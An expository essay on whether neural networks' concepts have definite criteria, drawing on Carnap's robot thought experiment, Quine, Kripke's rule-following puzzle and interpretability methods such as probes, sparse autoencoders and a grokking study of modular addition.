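# Whether a neural network's concepts have definite criteria, and how an outside examiner could check them

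## What does it mean for a concept to have criteria?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers, adjusting them gradually until the outputs are close to what the makers want. Some networks sort photographs into classes such as "dog" and "cat". Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. Researchers who study either kind often say that a network has the concept of a dog, or of an animal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different instances or contexts, and gives "a dog" as one example.

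Saying that a network has the concept of a dog suggests that an input must meet some condition before the network treats it as a dog. That condition is the concept's criterion of application. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether human concepts have criteria at all. Much of the same difficulty arises when we ask whether a network's concepts have them, and whether someone who did not build the network could find them.

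### Extension and intension

The extension of a concept is the set of actual things it applies to. For "dog", that is every dog there is. The intension is the general condition something must meet for the concept to apply. It also covers cases that never arise, such as a dog with blue fur or a dog born on Mars.

Two concepts can agree in extension (what they apply to) but differ in intension (what they mean). Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, gives a standard example: "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps apply to exactly the same creatures, yet they differ in meaning. An imaginary animal with a heart and no kidneys would fit only the first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* has a harder pair, "triangular figure" and "trilateral figure". Every possible figure that fits one also fits the other, even though the first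 condition concerns angles and the second concerns sides. So even a complete list of a network's classifications of every possible case might leave open which condition produced them. This matters to someone who wants to know what the network computes, but not to someone who only wants to predict its outputs.

Even the coarser difference causes problems in practice. Suppose that every dog in a collection of photographs wears a collar and no other animal does. "Dog" and "animal with a collar" then have the same extension within the collection, and a network that classifies every photograph correctly may be using either. Räz (2022) makes the general point about deep neural networks (networks with many stages of computation) in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*: labelled examples give only part of an extension, which is not enough to determine meaning. He notes that if a neuron responds to the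 part of a picture that shows an aeroplane, that part can equally be described as a tube with wings. A photograph of a dog without a collar would rule out the collar hypothesis, but other hypotheses would remain. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed identifying intensions by asking about possible cases as well as actual ones and, for a machine, by deriving the condition for applying a concept from the machine's construction.

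The same distinction applies to the relation between "dog" and "animal". Every actual dog is an animal, which is a fact about the two concepts' extensions. The claim that "dog" includes "animal" is stronger. It means that nothing could meet the criteria for "dog" without meeting those for "animal". Kant described this relation as one concept being contained in another. "Animal" is then the parent concept and "dog" the child.

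### Definitions and their rivals

The oldest way to write down an intension is as a definition. On the classical theory, which goes back at least to Socrates' search for what all pious things share, a complex concept has conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, having four sides is necessary for being a square, while being a four-sided, regular plane figure is both necessary and sufficient. One tests a proposed definition by looking for counterexamples. "A four-sided, closed plane figure" is too broad because it includes trapezoids, and "a red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow because it excludes blue squares. A blue square would be a counterexample even if no one had ever drawn one, because a definition has to hold for possible cases too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some versions of the theory also require a definition to determine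 whether each possible thing falls under the concept, and to contain no vague terms.

Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, attribute the theory's appeal to how much it explains with one mechanism. To categorise something as a bird, a person checks whether each constituent of "bird" applies to it. To learn the concept, the person assembles the constituents in light of experience. Inclusion would need no further mechanism, because if "animal" is a constituent of "dog", whatever passes the test for "dog" has already passed the test for "animal".

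Very few definitions have survived scrutiny. Philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. But a man might watch what he takes to be this year's Wimbledon final, see McEnroe beat Connors, and conclude that McEnroe is this year's champion, when the broadcaster is actually showing last year's match and McEnroe happens to have won again. His belief is true and justified, yet few people would say that he knows McEnroe is the champion. Even "bachelor", the standard example of a definable word, has unclear cases, such as the Pope.

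One objection to defining dogs as animals comes from Hilary Putnam, who imagined people discovering that cats are robots controlled by Martians. If such a discovery is possible, being an animal is not part of the definition of "cat", and the same reasoning applies to "dog". Putnam and Saul Kripke also argued that people can have a concept without knowing what determines which things it applies to. For example, atomic number determines what is gold, but people had the concept of gold long before they knew about atomic numbers.

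Defenders of definitions can answer that people follow definitions tacitly, without being able to report them. Margolis and Laurence doubt this, partly because experiments have found no sign of such definitions. If "convince" meant "cause to believe", it should take more mental effort to process than "believe", and nobody has shown that it does. The tacit-definition reply may hold up better for networks, because researchers never relied on introspection to study them and anyone with access to a network's numbers can inspect the whole mechanism.

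Psychologists mostly abandoned the classical theory for a different reason. People rate robins as better examples of birds than chickens, and they answer "Is a robin a bird?" faster and with fewer errors than the same question about chickens. On the classical theory, everything that meets the criteria is equally a member. Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked people to list the properties of various categories and found that more typical members share more properties with the rest of their category. Prototype theory, which builds on such results, holds that a concept encodes properties its members tend to have, and that a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them.

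Prototype theory explains well why robins come to mind before chickens, but it explains poorly which things a concept applies to. Grey hair and glasses are typical of grandmothers, but they would lead us to count Mrs Doubtfire, a film character whom Robin Williams plays in disguise, and to leave out Tina Turner, who is a grandmother. Prototype theory still allows definite criteria, since "has at least six of these ten properties" is as definite a condition as "has all ten". But it doesn't require any one property, which makes it less certain that everything that counts as a dog also counts as an animal. A toy robot with four legs, a tail and a bark might be close enough to the typical dog but too far from the typical animal.

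According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists have come to accept that people use prototypes, remembered examples and theories about underlying causes, and use different ones on different occasions, even for the same subject matter. For example, children who hear about an animal that was born a skunk but came to look and behave like a cat reliably say that it is still a skunk, though they presumably recognise most skunks by their looks.

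Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a similar distinction between criteria and symptoms. Suppose medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus in a patient's blood is then the criterion of angina, while an inflamed throat is a symptom, which experience has shown to accompany the bacillus. Wittgenstein thought that most people, if asked which phenomenon is the criterion and which the symptom, could answer only by making an arbitrary decision on the spot, and that doctors manage well without deciding. Fur, snouts and leashes may also appear together in a network's training photographs, but no convention settles which of them belong to the network's criterion for "dog". If adding a leash to a picture is enough to change the network's classification to "dog", then the leash is part of its criterion, however accidental it looks to a person. The word "symptom"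 better fits an examiner's evidence. A pattern inside the network that usually accompanies the classification "dog" may be a symptom that the network is using its criterion, but not part of the criterion itself.

Friedrich Waismann, who had read Wittgenstein's drafts, raised a problem that remains whichever criterion we choose. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains his 1945 idea that a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and asked whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. He distinguished this from vagueness. A vague word such as "tall" has doubtful cases in daily life, and people can remove them by agreeing on a cutoff, such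 as 1.835 metres. Open texture involves cases nobody has thought to consider. "Mother" raised no such difficulty until medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the ovum and another to carry the child.

Many philosophers exempt words for natural kinds because they think future science will settle the new cases. But Waismann's own example was gold. He asked what people would say of a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new sort of radiation. A later article, *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticizes him for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. That criticism seems fair for the giant cat, since one can be unsure what a creature is even if there is a fact of the matter. It is less damaging for "mother", because the question of who the real mother is may stay open even when everyone knows all the biological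 facts.

### Three demands on a determinate concept

Saying that a concept is definite can mean that it has a sharp boundary, that someone can state the condition for applying it, or that this condition stays the same. These properties are independent, and arguments about networks go wrong when people treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A concept has a sharp boundary if every case falls on one side or the other. Otherwise it has a zone of indeterminacy, made up of the cases in which a system neither clearly applies nor clearly withholds the concept. A network may have such a zone even though it returns some output for any picture it can read, including one of Waismann's cat. The output is often a score, and however exact the score is, the boundary is only as sharp as the rule that turns scores into verdicts. If a picture of a wolf gets 0.51 for "dog" on a scale from 0 to 1, a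 fixed cut-off at 0.5 makes the verdict "dog", but if there is no fixed cut-off, it is hard to say what the network's verdict is.

A concept can have a sharp boundary that nobody can state. For a trained classifier with a fixed cut-off, the shortest accurate statement of the condition might be the entire calculation, with its millions of multiplications. A condition can also be easy to state but have no sharp boundary, as with "a heavy dog".

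Constancy requires that the condition be the same on different occasions and for different purposes. Shapiro and Roberts point out that cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Either grouping may be definite. People's answers also vary when their purpose stays the same. In an experiment described in the textbook chapter *The Elements of Cognition*, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978) asked people questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" twice, two weeks apart. On borderline items, people changed their minds up to 22% of the time. The boundary may have moved, or there may be a fixed zone of indeterminacy within which people more or less guess. Retesting alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the same problem arises when a network gives two different answers to the same question.

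Of the three demands, Barez and colleagues build only constancy into their definition of a concept. They don't require a sharp boundary, or that anyone be able to state the condition, since a network's concept may have no natural human description. The word "bank" may mean a river bank or a financial institution, but once the context has settled which, they expect the concept "financial institution" to remain sufficiently stable from one context to the next. Whether a network has a concept of "dog" in their sense therefore depends partly on whether such stability holds, which can be tested by experiment.

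### Inside a network

A network computes in stages, called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers and passes on another. The list that a layer produces for an input $x$ is its activation, $h(x)$. If the list has $d$ entries, one can picture $h(x)$ as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. (A language model produces one such list for each piece of the text, roughly a word or part of a word.)

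An entry in the list often corresponds to a single neuron, and researchers first hoped to find one neuron per concept. A neuron would stand for "blue", for example, if its number were large on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if changing the number made the output more or less about blue. Some neurons behave like this, but many respond to several things with no evident connection. Räz mentions one that responds to both cats and cars.

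Researchers therefore also look for concepts in combinations of entries. A concept direction is a line in the space of activations, written as a list $\phi$ of $d$ numbers. Multiplying each entry of $h(x)$ by the matching entry of $\phi$ and adding the results gives a score, $\phi^{\top}h(x)$, for how strongly the concept is present. When one line is not enough, a concept subspace of several dimensions may work. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis that concepts are directions a useful approximation in some settings, but see substantial evidence against it as a universal law. Even where the hypothesis holds, a direction gives only a score. A criterion with a sharp boundary also needs a cut-off $t$, so that the concept applies when $\phi^{\top}h(x) > t$.

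One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a concept is present. The examiner collects inputs with and without dogs, records the activations, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds, the activations contain information that separates the groups, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information. Because the examiner chose the examples, the probe may also be detecting something other than dogs that differs between the groups, such as collars.

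A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where the $\phi_i$ are the items and, for any one input, nearly all of the strengths $\alpha_i$ are zero. The dictionary is part of what the second network learns, and it may run to thousands or millions of items. Each item is a feature, active on some inputs and silent on the rest. (Barez and colleagues use "feature" more widely, for any structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it.) Someone still has to look at the inputs on which a feature is active and decide what to call it, which brings back the difficulty about partial extensions. Barez and colleagues also warn that many of the features may be illusory or play no causal part in the network's computation.

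To test for a causal role, researchers change or remove some of the activation and see what happens to the output. For example, they have made language models more or less likely to refuse requests by adding or removing a single direction. This is better evidence than a probe's success because it shows that the direction affects behaviour. It does not show that the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal, and Barez and colleagues caution against that inference.

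### Label, word and internal representation

The phrase "the network's concept of a dog" can refer to an output label, the use of a word or an internal representation. In an image classifier, "dog" is one of a fixed list of labels that the makers chose, and its criterion is whatever a picture must be like to receive that label. A language model has no such list. It uses the word "dog" in descriptions and answers, and the criterion is the condition under which it would call something a dog. That condition may change from one question to the next.

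The internal representation is a direction, a subspace or a feature in the activations. Cognitive scientists will find this sense of "concept" the most familiar because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the default view in their field is that concepts are mental representations. Räz gives a less demanding account, which ties concepts to abilities without assuming consciousness or mental states. He counts representing some inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal, as part of having a concept's meaning.

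An internal representation need not match any label. A network that learns to classify cats and dogs may come to represent fur, heads and paws, though its only labels are "cat" and "dog". In a study that Räz reviews, researchers found an aeroplane detector in a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. A label may also lack a single internal counterpart, if the network can arrive at the label "dog" in several ways. Evidence about a network's representations, its labels or its use of words is therefore weak evidence about the other two. A language model might write "a dog is an animal" whenever anyone asks, because such sentences are common in its training text. It would then be using the two words correctly, but this would not show whether the internal state that responds to dogs has any connection with the one that responds to animals.

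## What can an examiner learn from a machine's blueprint?

In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) began his account of how to find intensions by imagining a linguist who knows no German and studies how one speaker, Karl, uses it. The linguist points at things, asks Karl whether each is a "Hund" (dog), and sorts them by whether he says yes, says no, or won't say either. The more things Karl won't classify, the vaguer the word is for him, leaving aside cases where he merely lacks information. The linguist may misunderstand Karl and has to guess about things Karl has not seen. But these are ordinary risks of empirical work, and Carnap took it that even his opponents accepted this way of finding an extension.

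Finding a word's intension requires more than knowing which things the word applies to. Suppose two linguists agree on which of the world's animals Karl calls "Pferd", but one writes "horse" in the dictionary and the other writes "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, they can't settle which entry is right by showing Karl an animal.

Carnap's solution was to ask about unicorns even though none exist. The linguist can describe something like a horse with a single horn in the middle of its forehead, point at a real horse and describe the change, or hold up a picture. If Karl would call such a thing a Pferd, that supports the entry "horse or unicorn", and if he wouldn't, that supports "horse". The two entries predict different answers, so they are rival empirical hypotheses even though they cover the same actual things. Carnap expected some readers to object that ordinary people won't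 discuss what doesn't exist, and replied that they do so all the time when they talk about dreams, fairy tales and plans that may come to nothing.

The cases may even break the laws of nature. If Karl is convinced that all horses are warm-blooded, the linguist should still ask him about a cold-blooded one, because the answer separates what Karl believes about horses from what he requires of something to call it a horse. In general, the linguist starts from a specimen and varies its size, shape, colour and so on to find out which variations the word still applies to.

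This procedure also uncovers a kind of vagueness that is hard to see in actual cases. For almost every living animal, Karl is sure whether to call it "Mensch" (human being). But if the linguist describes creatures halfway between a human and a dog, or a human and a hawk, Karl will often have no answer, because he has never needed one. Carnap concluded that Karl does not completely understand his own word. An examiner who tested a network only on ordinary photographs could miss its zone of indeterminacy in the same way.

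### The robot

Carnap made the intension of a predicate $Q$ relative to a speaker $X$: it is the condition under which $X$ is willing to apply $Q$ to an object $y$. To allow for vagueness, he replaced the single condition with a pair of properties:

$$X \text{ affirms } Q \text{ of } y \iff F_1(y), \qquad X \text{ denies } Q \text{ of } y \iff F_2(y)$$

An object with neither property falls in the zone of indeterminacy. For example, a machine might answer "yes" to "Is this light red?" for wavelengths above 630 nanometres and "no" below 600, and give no answer in between. $F_1$ is then "above 630", $F_2$ is "below 600", and the boundary of "red" lies somewhere from 600 to 630 nanometres.

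On this definition, an intension is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Carnap described two ways to discover a disposition. Suppose an examiner wants to learn whether a car travelling at 10 miles per hour can reach a given acceleration on a level road. The behavioural method is to drive the car and see. The other method, which Carnap called structure analysis, is to study the motor and calculate the answer from the laws of physics. He thought structure analysis of Karl's nervous system was possible in theory but far beyond the physiology of his day, so he turned to a robot whose blueprint the examiner has.

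The robot has three inputs. It observes objects through input A. Input B takes a description of a kind of object in the robot's own language, perhaps as holes punched in a card. Input C takes a predicate. The examiner uses C with either A or B to ask whether the predicate applies to the object shown or to anything that fits the description. The robot answers yes, answers no, or abstains.

The examiner begins with input A. From the blueprint and the laws of physics, the examiner calculates which objects would produce a "yes" for a given predicate and which a "no", and so obtains $F_1$ and $F_2$. Doing this for several predicates gives the examiner a small vocabulary they can interpret and use to write descriptions for input B. For another predicate $P$, the calculation may show that the robot answers "yes" exactly when the description logically implies some condition $G_1$, and "no" exactly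 when it implies another condition $G_2$.

Suppose the examiner has already interpreted the robot's words for "horse-shaped" and "horned", and finds that $G_1$ for "Pferd" is "horse-shaped and hornless" and $G_2$ is "horned or not horse-shaped". A card reading "horse-shaped and horned" then gets a "no", so the examiner can settle the unicorn question without asking the robot anything. A card reading only "horse-shaped" implies neither condition because it omits whether the object is horned, so the robot abstains. This abstention isn't a sign of vagueness, since every object meets either $G_1$ or $G_2$.

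Carnap considered structure analysis more powerful than the behavioural method because it can give a general answer and, in favourable circumstances, a complete one. Questioning produces a finite list of responses, and any claim about further cases is an inductive guess. A derivation from the blueprint can cover all cases, including objects the examiner could never obtain.

He found one kind of case in which the calculation fails. To work out what the robot will do, the examiner may need to assume the law that iron is solid at 60 °F, since otherwise the robot's cogwheels might melt. If the examiner also assumes that someone shows the robot a piece of liquid iron at 60 °F, the assumptions contradict each other, and any response follows from them. Input B avoids the problem because the law doesn't rule out a card that describes liquid iron at 60 °F.

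### Quine's objection

Carnap was arguing against W. V. Quine, who held that once a word's extension is settled, the choice between "horse" and "horse or unicorn" is a matter of convenience. Quine compared the dictionary-maker to someone who reconstructs a statue of Hercules from its foot. The sculptor may get Hercules wrong, because there is a Hercules to get wrong. But until someone defines sameness of meaning, Quine wrote, there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about". (This was part of his wider attack on the idea that some sentences are true by virtue of meaning alone.)

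Carnap's paper offers the missing definition: two expressions are synonymous for a speaker if they have the same intension for that speaker. He also challenged Quine with the German words "Einhorn" (unicorn) and "Kobold" (goblin), which both have an empty extension because they apply to nothing. If a translation's correctness depended only on extensions, a dictionary that swapped the two words would be as good as any other. Carnap doubted that anyone who had learned both languages by using them would accept such a dictionary.

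The argument works well against the view that Carnap described. According to Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, Quine himself took it to be a serious challenge, and his later argument about translation, in *Word and Object* (1960), is partly an answer to it. To ask Karl about a unicorn, the linguist has to use Karl's words for "horn" and "forehead", and so must already have translated them. Pointing does not fully solve this. In Quine's best-known example, whenever a speaker is willing to say "gavagai" there is a rabbit present, but there are also rabbit parts attached to one another. Imaginary rabbits don't help either, since they have attached parts too. Quine concluded that a speaker's dispositions always fit more than one assignment of reference. (Carnap may have been less opposed to this than the dispute suggests. The article *Carnap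 and translational indeterminacy* argues that he had already made claims about reference relative to a chosen scheme in *Meaning and Necessity*, years before Quine's book.)

The two philosophers are right about different pairs of hypotheses. "Horse" and "horse or unicorn" differ over a case that a linguist can describe, as do "dog" and "animal with a collar". An examiner's choice between such hypotheses can be right or wrong, and showing the network the right picture can test it. "Rabbit" and "attached rabbit parts" predict the same responses in every possible case, so neither questioning the network nor calculating its responses will separate them. An examiner can ignore this difference when predicting what a network will do, but not when determining what its internal states represent.

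Mistakes are a more practical difficulty. If Karl sees a pony in bad light and calls it a dog, Carnap's definition seems to include that pony, seen in that light, in what "Hund" covers for him. Chalmers gives the example of someone who miscalculates and would say in any situation that 36 + 27 = 73. Carnap's account would then make the false equation true by virtue of what this person means. Chalmers proposes to ask what speakers would say if they reasoned ideally, but admits that the account then no longer gives an investigator a way to measure meaning.

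Philosophical Studies' *Volume 6, Issue 6* (1955) contains a critical note by Roderick Chisholm on Carnap's method, followed directly by Carnap's *On Some Concepts of Pragmatics*. According to Ambrus's *Carnap fizikalista hit-elméletei*, a Hungarian study of Carnap's theories of belief, Carnap said in that paper that he had long regarded belief as a theoretical notion that stimuli and behaviour alone cannot define. This matters for the earlier paper because what Karl says about an object depends on what he believes he is looking at as well as on what "Hund" means to him.

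An examiner can accept this consequence for a network, as with the leash. If an image classifier labels a photograph of a muffin "dog", the photograph meets the classifier's criterion for "dog". To call the label a mistake, the examiner needs a standard other than the network's dispositions. The makers' labels supply one, but it is the makers' standard rather than the network's. Saul Kripke later argued that dispositions cannot supply a standard for mistakes at all.

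### A language model as the robot

In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Bradley Allen proposes using a language model in place of Carnap's imaginary robot. The experimenter prompts the model with a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, and the model classifies the individual as falling under the concept or not. Allen formally treats a predicate's intension as a function that assigns to each possible world the set of things the predicate applies to there. The prompt is supposed to make the model compute this function.

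Allen's experiment differs greatly from Carnap's, although Allen presents it as the same one. Carnap's examiner enters a predicate without a definition and has to discover the criterion, whereas Allen's experimenter supplies the criterion. The answers therefore show how well the model applies a condition it was given. A model could do this perfectly and still use the same word quite differently when nobody defines it.

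*Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (Allen and Groth, 2024) describes a related experiment on two knowledge graphs, which are databases that record facts such as which class a thing belongs to. Allen and Groth drew 20 classes from Wikidata, which volunteers and automated tools compile, and 19 from CaLiGraph, which software extracts mostly from Wikipedia. For each class they chose 20 members and up to 20 non-members from a broader class that contains it, which made the task harder because the non-members were at least the right general kind of thing. One question was whether Iosif Nemes is a Romania international rugby union player. Seven language models received descriptions of the class and the individual, wrote a rationale, and then answered "positive" or "negative".

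The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with Wikidata 83% of the time and with CaLiGraph 90% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. The weakest result was 56%, from a much smaller model on CaLiGraph. All seven models are old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

GPT-4's disagreements with the databases are more informative. One of the two researchers reviewed all 213 by hand and attributed 40.9% to errors in the databases, 30.0% to faulty reasoning by the model, and 29.1% to descriptions that lacked information the model needed. These percentages rest on one person's judgement. Some of the Wikidata descriptions contained only the individual's name. Carnap's robot would have abstained in such cases, but the experiment allowed only two answers. That is a problem with the design however the disagreements are classified, because a lack of information was recorded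 as a verdict.

An experiment closer to Carnap's would leave out the definition, allow a third answer, and vary the descriptions one property at a time to find which properties change the verdict. Even then, a model that handles only text would have no input A. Carnap's examiner first learns some of the robot's words by working out its responses to objects, and only then writes descriptions. With a text-only model, the examiner starts with descriptions and has to assume that the model uses "horn" roughly as English speakers do. Allen accepts that the method depends on such an assumption, and defends it with Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a model's words inherit some meaning from its training texts. A model that also accepts pictures has something closer to input A.

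The prompt adds a difficulty because it combines inputs that Carnap kept apart. Heck, in *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority*, describes a speaker who discovers that most people, and the dictionaries, use "bachelor" for a man who is not in a sexually exclusive relationship. It would be rational for this speaker to stop accepting "All bachelors are unmarried". But the speaker is already disposed to respond to such a discovery this way, so the dispositions don't mark where the meaning changes.

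Something similar happens when a prompt mentions in passing that "dog" should include wolves, and the model then calls a wolf a dog. One could say that the prompt changed the model's criterion, or that the criterion always contained a clause about following instructions. The examiner has to decide which parts of a prompt describe the object and which set the context, and can't determine this from a record of the model's responses.

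### From the robot to a trained network

A trained network is in one respect a better subject for structure analysis than Carnap's robot, because it is a piece of arithmetic, and anyone who has its numbers and its program has the whole blueprint. An examiner can work out its responses without any physics, and every grid of pixels is a legitimate input, even a picture of an impossible scene, so nothing like the liquid iron problem arises. For a language model that picks its words partly at random, the blueprint fixes the probability of each response. But the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not publish the numbers of their main models, so outside examiners have to use the behavioural method on them.

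But calculating a network's response to one input is the same as running the network on it. So for single cases, Carnap's two methods are the same, and an examiner learns nothing from the complete blueprint that they couldn't learn by asking unlimited questions. Structure analysis has an advantage only if the examiner can derive a statement about all inputs.

This is easy in very small systems. Suppose a classifier receives two measurements of an animal, $a$ and $b$. It outputs "horse" when $2a + b > 5$, outputs "not a horse" when $2a + b < 4$, and otherwise abstains. The first inequality is $F_1$ and the second is $F_2$. Together they cover infinitely many animals, and anyone can read them off the blueprint.

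Larger networks quickly lose this simplicity. In a common design, a neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. For any given pattern of neurons above and below their thresholds, the final score is still a weighted sum of the inputs, as in the small classifier. But each pattern has its own weights, so writing out $F_1$ may take a separate set of inequalities for each pattern. A network with 100 such neurons has up to $2^{100}$ patterns, about $10^{30}$, although many of them may never occur. Checking the inputs one at a time is even less practical, because there are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, and most photographs are far larger.

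A network's numbers are also less helpful than the word "blueprint" suggests. An engineer's drawing of a car identifies the motor and the brake, and someone put each part there for a reason. Training sets a network's numbers without recording what any of them is for. The examiner therefore has a complete description of the mechanism but no account of how it is organised.

Carnap also required $F_1$ and $F_2$ to be observable properties, or definable in terms of observable ones. Pixel brightness is observable, so for a classifier with fixed cut-offs, the entire calculation from pixels to classification counts as a definition of $F_1$, though it only restates the program. An examiner who asks what the network counts as a dog wants something more like a dictionary entry, in words such as "fur" and "snout".

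To prove from the blueprint that every picture of a Labrador gets the label "dog", an examiner would need a definition of "picture of a Labrador" in terms of pixels, and nobody has one. The examiner can state exact conditions on pixels, or familiar conditions on animals, but can rarely connect the two by calculation. Most claims made in everyday words therefore depend on testing examples, even when the examiner has every number in the network.

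In practice, an examiner may have to settle for less than Carnap's "exactly when", and look for one property that guarantees a "yes" and another that guarantees a "no":

$$F_1(x) \Rightarrow \text{yes}, \qquad F_2(x) \Rightarrow \text{no}$$

Inputs with neither property then form a gap, but the network may still give a definite answer on every one of them, for reasons the examiner hasn't found. If the examiner later finds a more general $F_1$, the gap shrinks even though the network hasn't changed.

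Most networks have no counterpart to the robot's third answer unless someone has trained them to abstain. The examiner can construct one from the score by counting 0.9 or more as "yes", 0.1 or less as "no", and anything between as an abstention. But the width of the abstention range then depends partly on the examiner's choice of cutoffs, and nothing guarantees that strange cases, such as Waismann's gigantic cat, will get scores within it.

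A language model may write that it is unsure because the case is borderline, because the description is too thin, or because its training encouraged caution. An examiner can partly tell these causes apart by adding detail. The robot that abstained on "horse-shaped" would answer "yes" to "horse-shaped and hornless", so it abstained because the card's description was too thin. If a machine gives no verdict on whether light of 615 nanometres is red, even when it receives the exact wavelength, a thin description is unlikely to be the reason.

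## Is there a fact about which rule a network follows?

If an intension is a set of dispositions, as Carnap held, it is hard to see how anyone could apply their own concept wrongly. Saul Kripke built a much more general argument around this difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His main example is addition, which has none of the vagueness of "dog" or "gold".

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that this is the wrong answer, given what you have always meant by "plus". According to the sceptic, you meant a different function, called quus:

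$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum you have worked out fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about you made your word "plus" mean plus rather than quus. If there is no such fact, nothing about your past use made either 125 or 5 the right answer for you to give.

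Saying that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, doesn't answer the sceptic. You have only ever counted finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can give "count" a deviant reading too. Kripke let his opponent appeal to any fact about the person's past behaviour or state of mind, so the puzzle would remain even for an observer who knew everything about you. It also arises outside arithmetic, since your past use of "dog" also fits "dog born before 2050, or cat born after".

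A network's training examples are a finite history of the same kind. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) draw this comparison for language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They argue that success on the training examples, or on further test examples, cannot by itself show that a model has learned one rule rather than another.

### The reply from dispositions

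A natural answer to the sceptic is that you were disposed to say 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. Someone who meant quus would have been disposed to say 5. Barman and colleagues respond by asking how you know that your disposition is for plus and not for quus.

That question is easy to answer about a network, though hard to answer about a person. An examiner who has the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, can enter 68 and 57 and look at the output. The weights determine the network's response, or the probability of each possible response, for every input it can accept, including inputs nobody will ever enter.

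Kripke also objected that a person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. A network's input length is also limited, but if its task is finite, its dispositions can cover the whole task. The dispositional reply is therefore stronger for a small network than for a person, but two objections remain.

One problem is that dispositions include errors, as with Chalmers's example of someone who would always say that 36 + 27 is 73. Counting only the answers a person would give under good conditions, when rested and attentive, doesn't exclude this error, because this person would say 73 even then. Defining "good conditions" as those under which the person adds correctly assumes that the person meant addition, which is what needed to be shown.

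The other objection is that dispositions determine only how someone will answer, while what they mean by a word is supposed to determine how they should answer. Even a complete list of their actual and possible responses would not show which ones are mistakes. Kripke thought the same problem applied to machines. A real machine can break down, and whether a particular output counts as a breakdown depends on what the machine's designer intended it to compute.

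Kripke answered that the standard comes from a community whose members correct one another. Nunes and Antunes (2024) take a similar view in *Machines of Meaning*, where they define a symbol as the rendering of a social norm. Barman and colleagues point out that other people continually correct a speaker, whereas a model under test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgements. If Kripke was right, the standard for a network's mistakes comes from its makers or users, and an examiner won't find it in the weights.

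### The disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, raised a closely related problem for theories that say an internal symbol means whatever causes it to appear. Suppose a detector inside an image network is active on pictures of dogs and some pictures of foxes. It may mean "dog" and be wrong about the foxes, or it may mean "dog or fox" and be right every time. If it means whatever activates it, then it means "dog or fox", and in general no detector can be wrong about anything.

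Fodor's solution was that the error depends on the correct use, but not the reverse. Foxes set off the detector only because dogs do, but dogs would still set it off if foxes didn't. This is difficult to check in a person. In a network, an examiner could try to train away the response to foxes and see whether the response to dogs survives, then try it the other way round. But with enough labelled pictures, the examiner could probably remove either response and keep the other, so the result would depend more on the retraining than on what the original detector meant.

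Another approach is to ask what training selected the detector for. If the training set contained foxes labeled "not a dog", training pushed the network away from responding to foxes, so there is some sense in calling such a response an error. If the training set contained no foxes, then "dog" and "dog or fox" fit the examples equally well, just as plus and quus both fit your past sums.

The disjunction can also be much wider. Seo (2024), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective*, notes that a network which sorts pictures into cars, dogs and cats might arrive at "dog" by ruling out the other two. Its condition for "dog" would then be "neither a car nor a cat", which also covers foxes and teapots. Testing the network on a picture of a teapot would reveal this, so there is a fact about which pictures it calls dogs, though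 that fact doesn't settle whether it is wrong about the teapot.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Kripke's example has a close counterpart in networks that learned to add. Adding modulo 12 means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 12. Eight plus six is then two, just as a six-hour journey that starts at eight o'clock ends at two.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, a network of the same general design as a language model, to add modulo 113. It took two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the other pairs right. Researchers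 call this delayed success grokking.

The early and late versions of this network agree on every training pair but disagree on many others, so the early version is a real counterpart of someone who means quus. But anyone can find out which function each version computes by running both on all 12,769 pairs.

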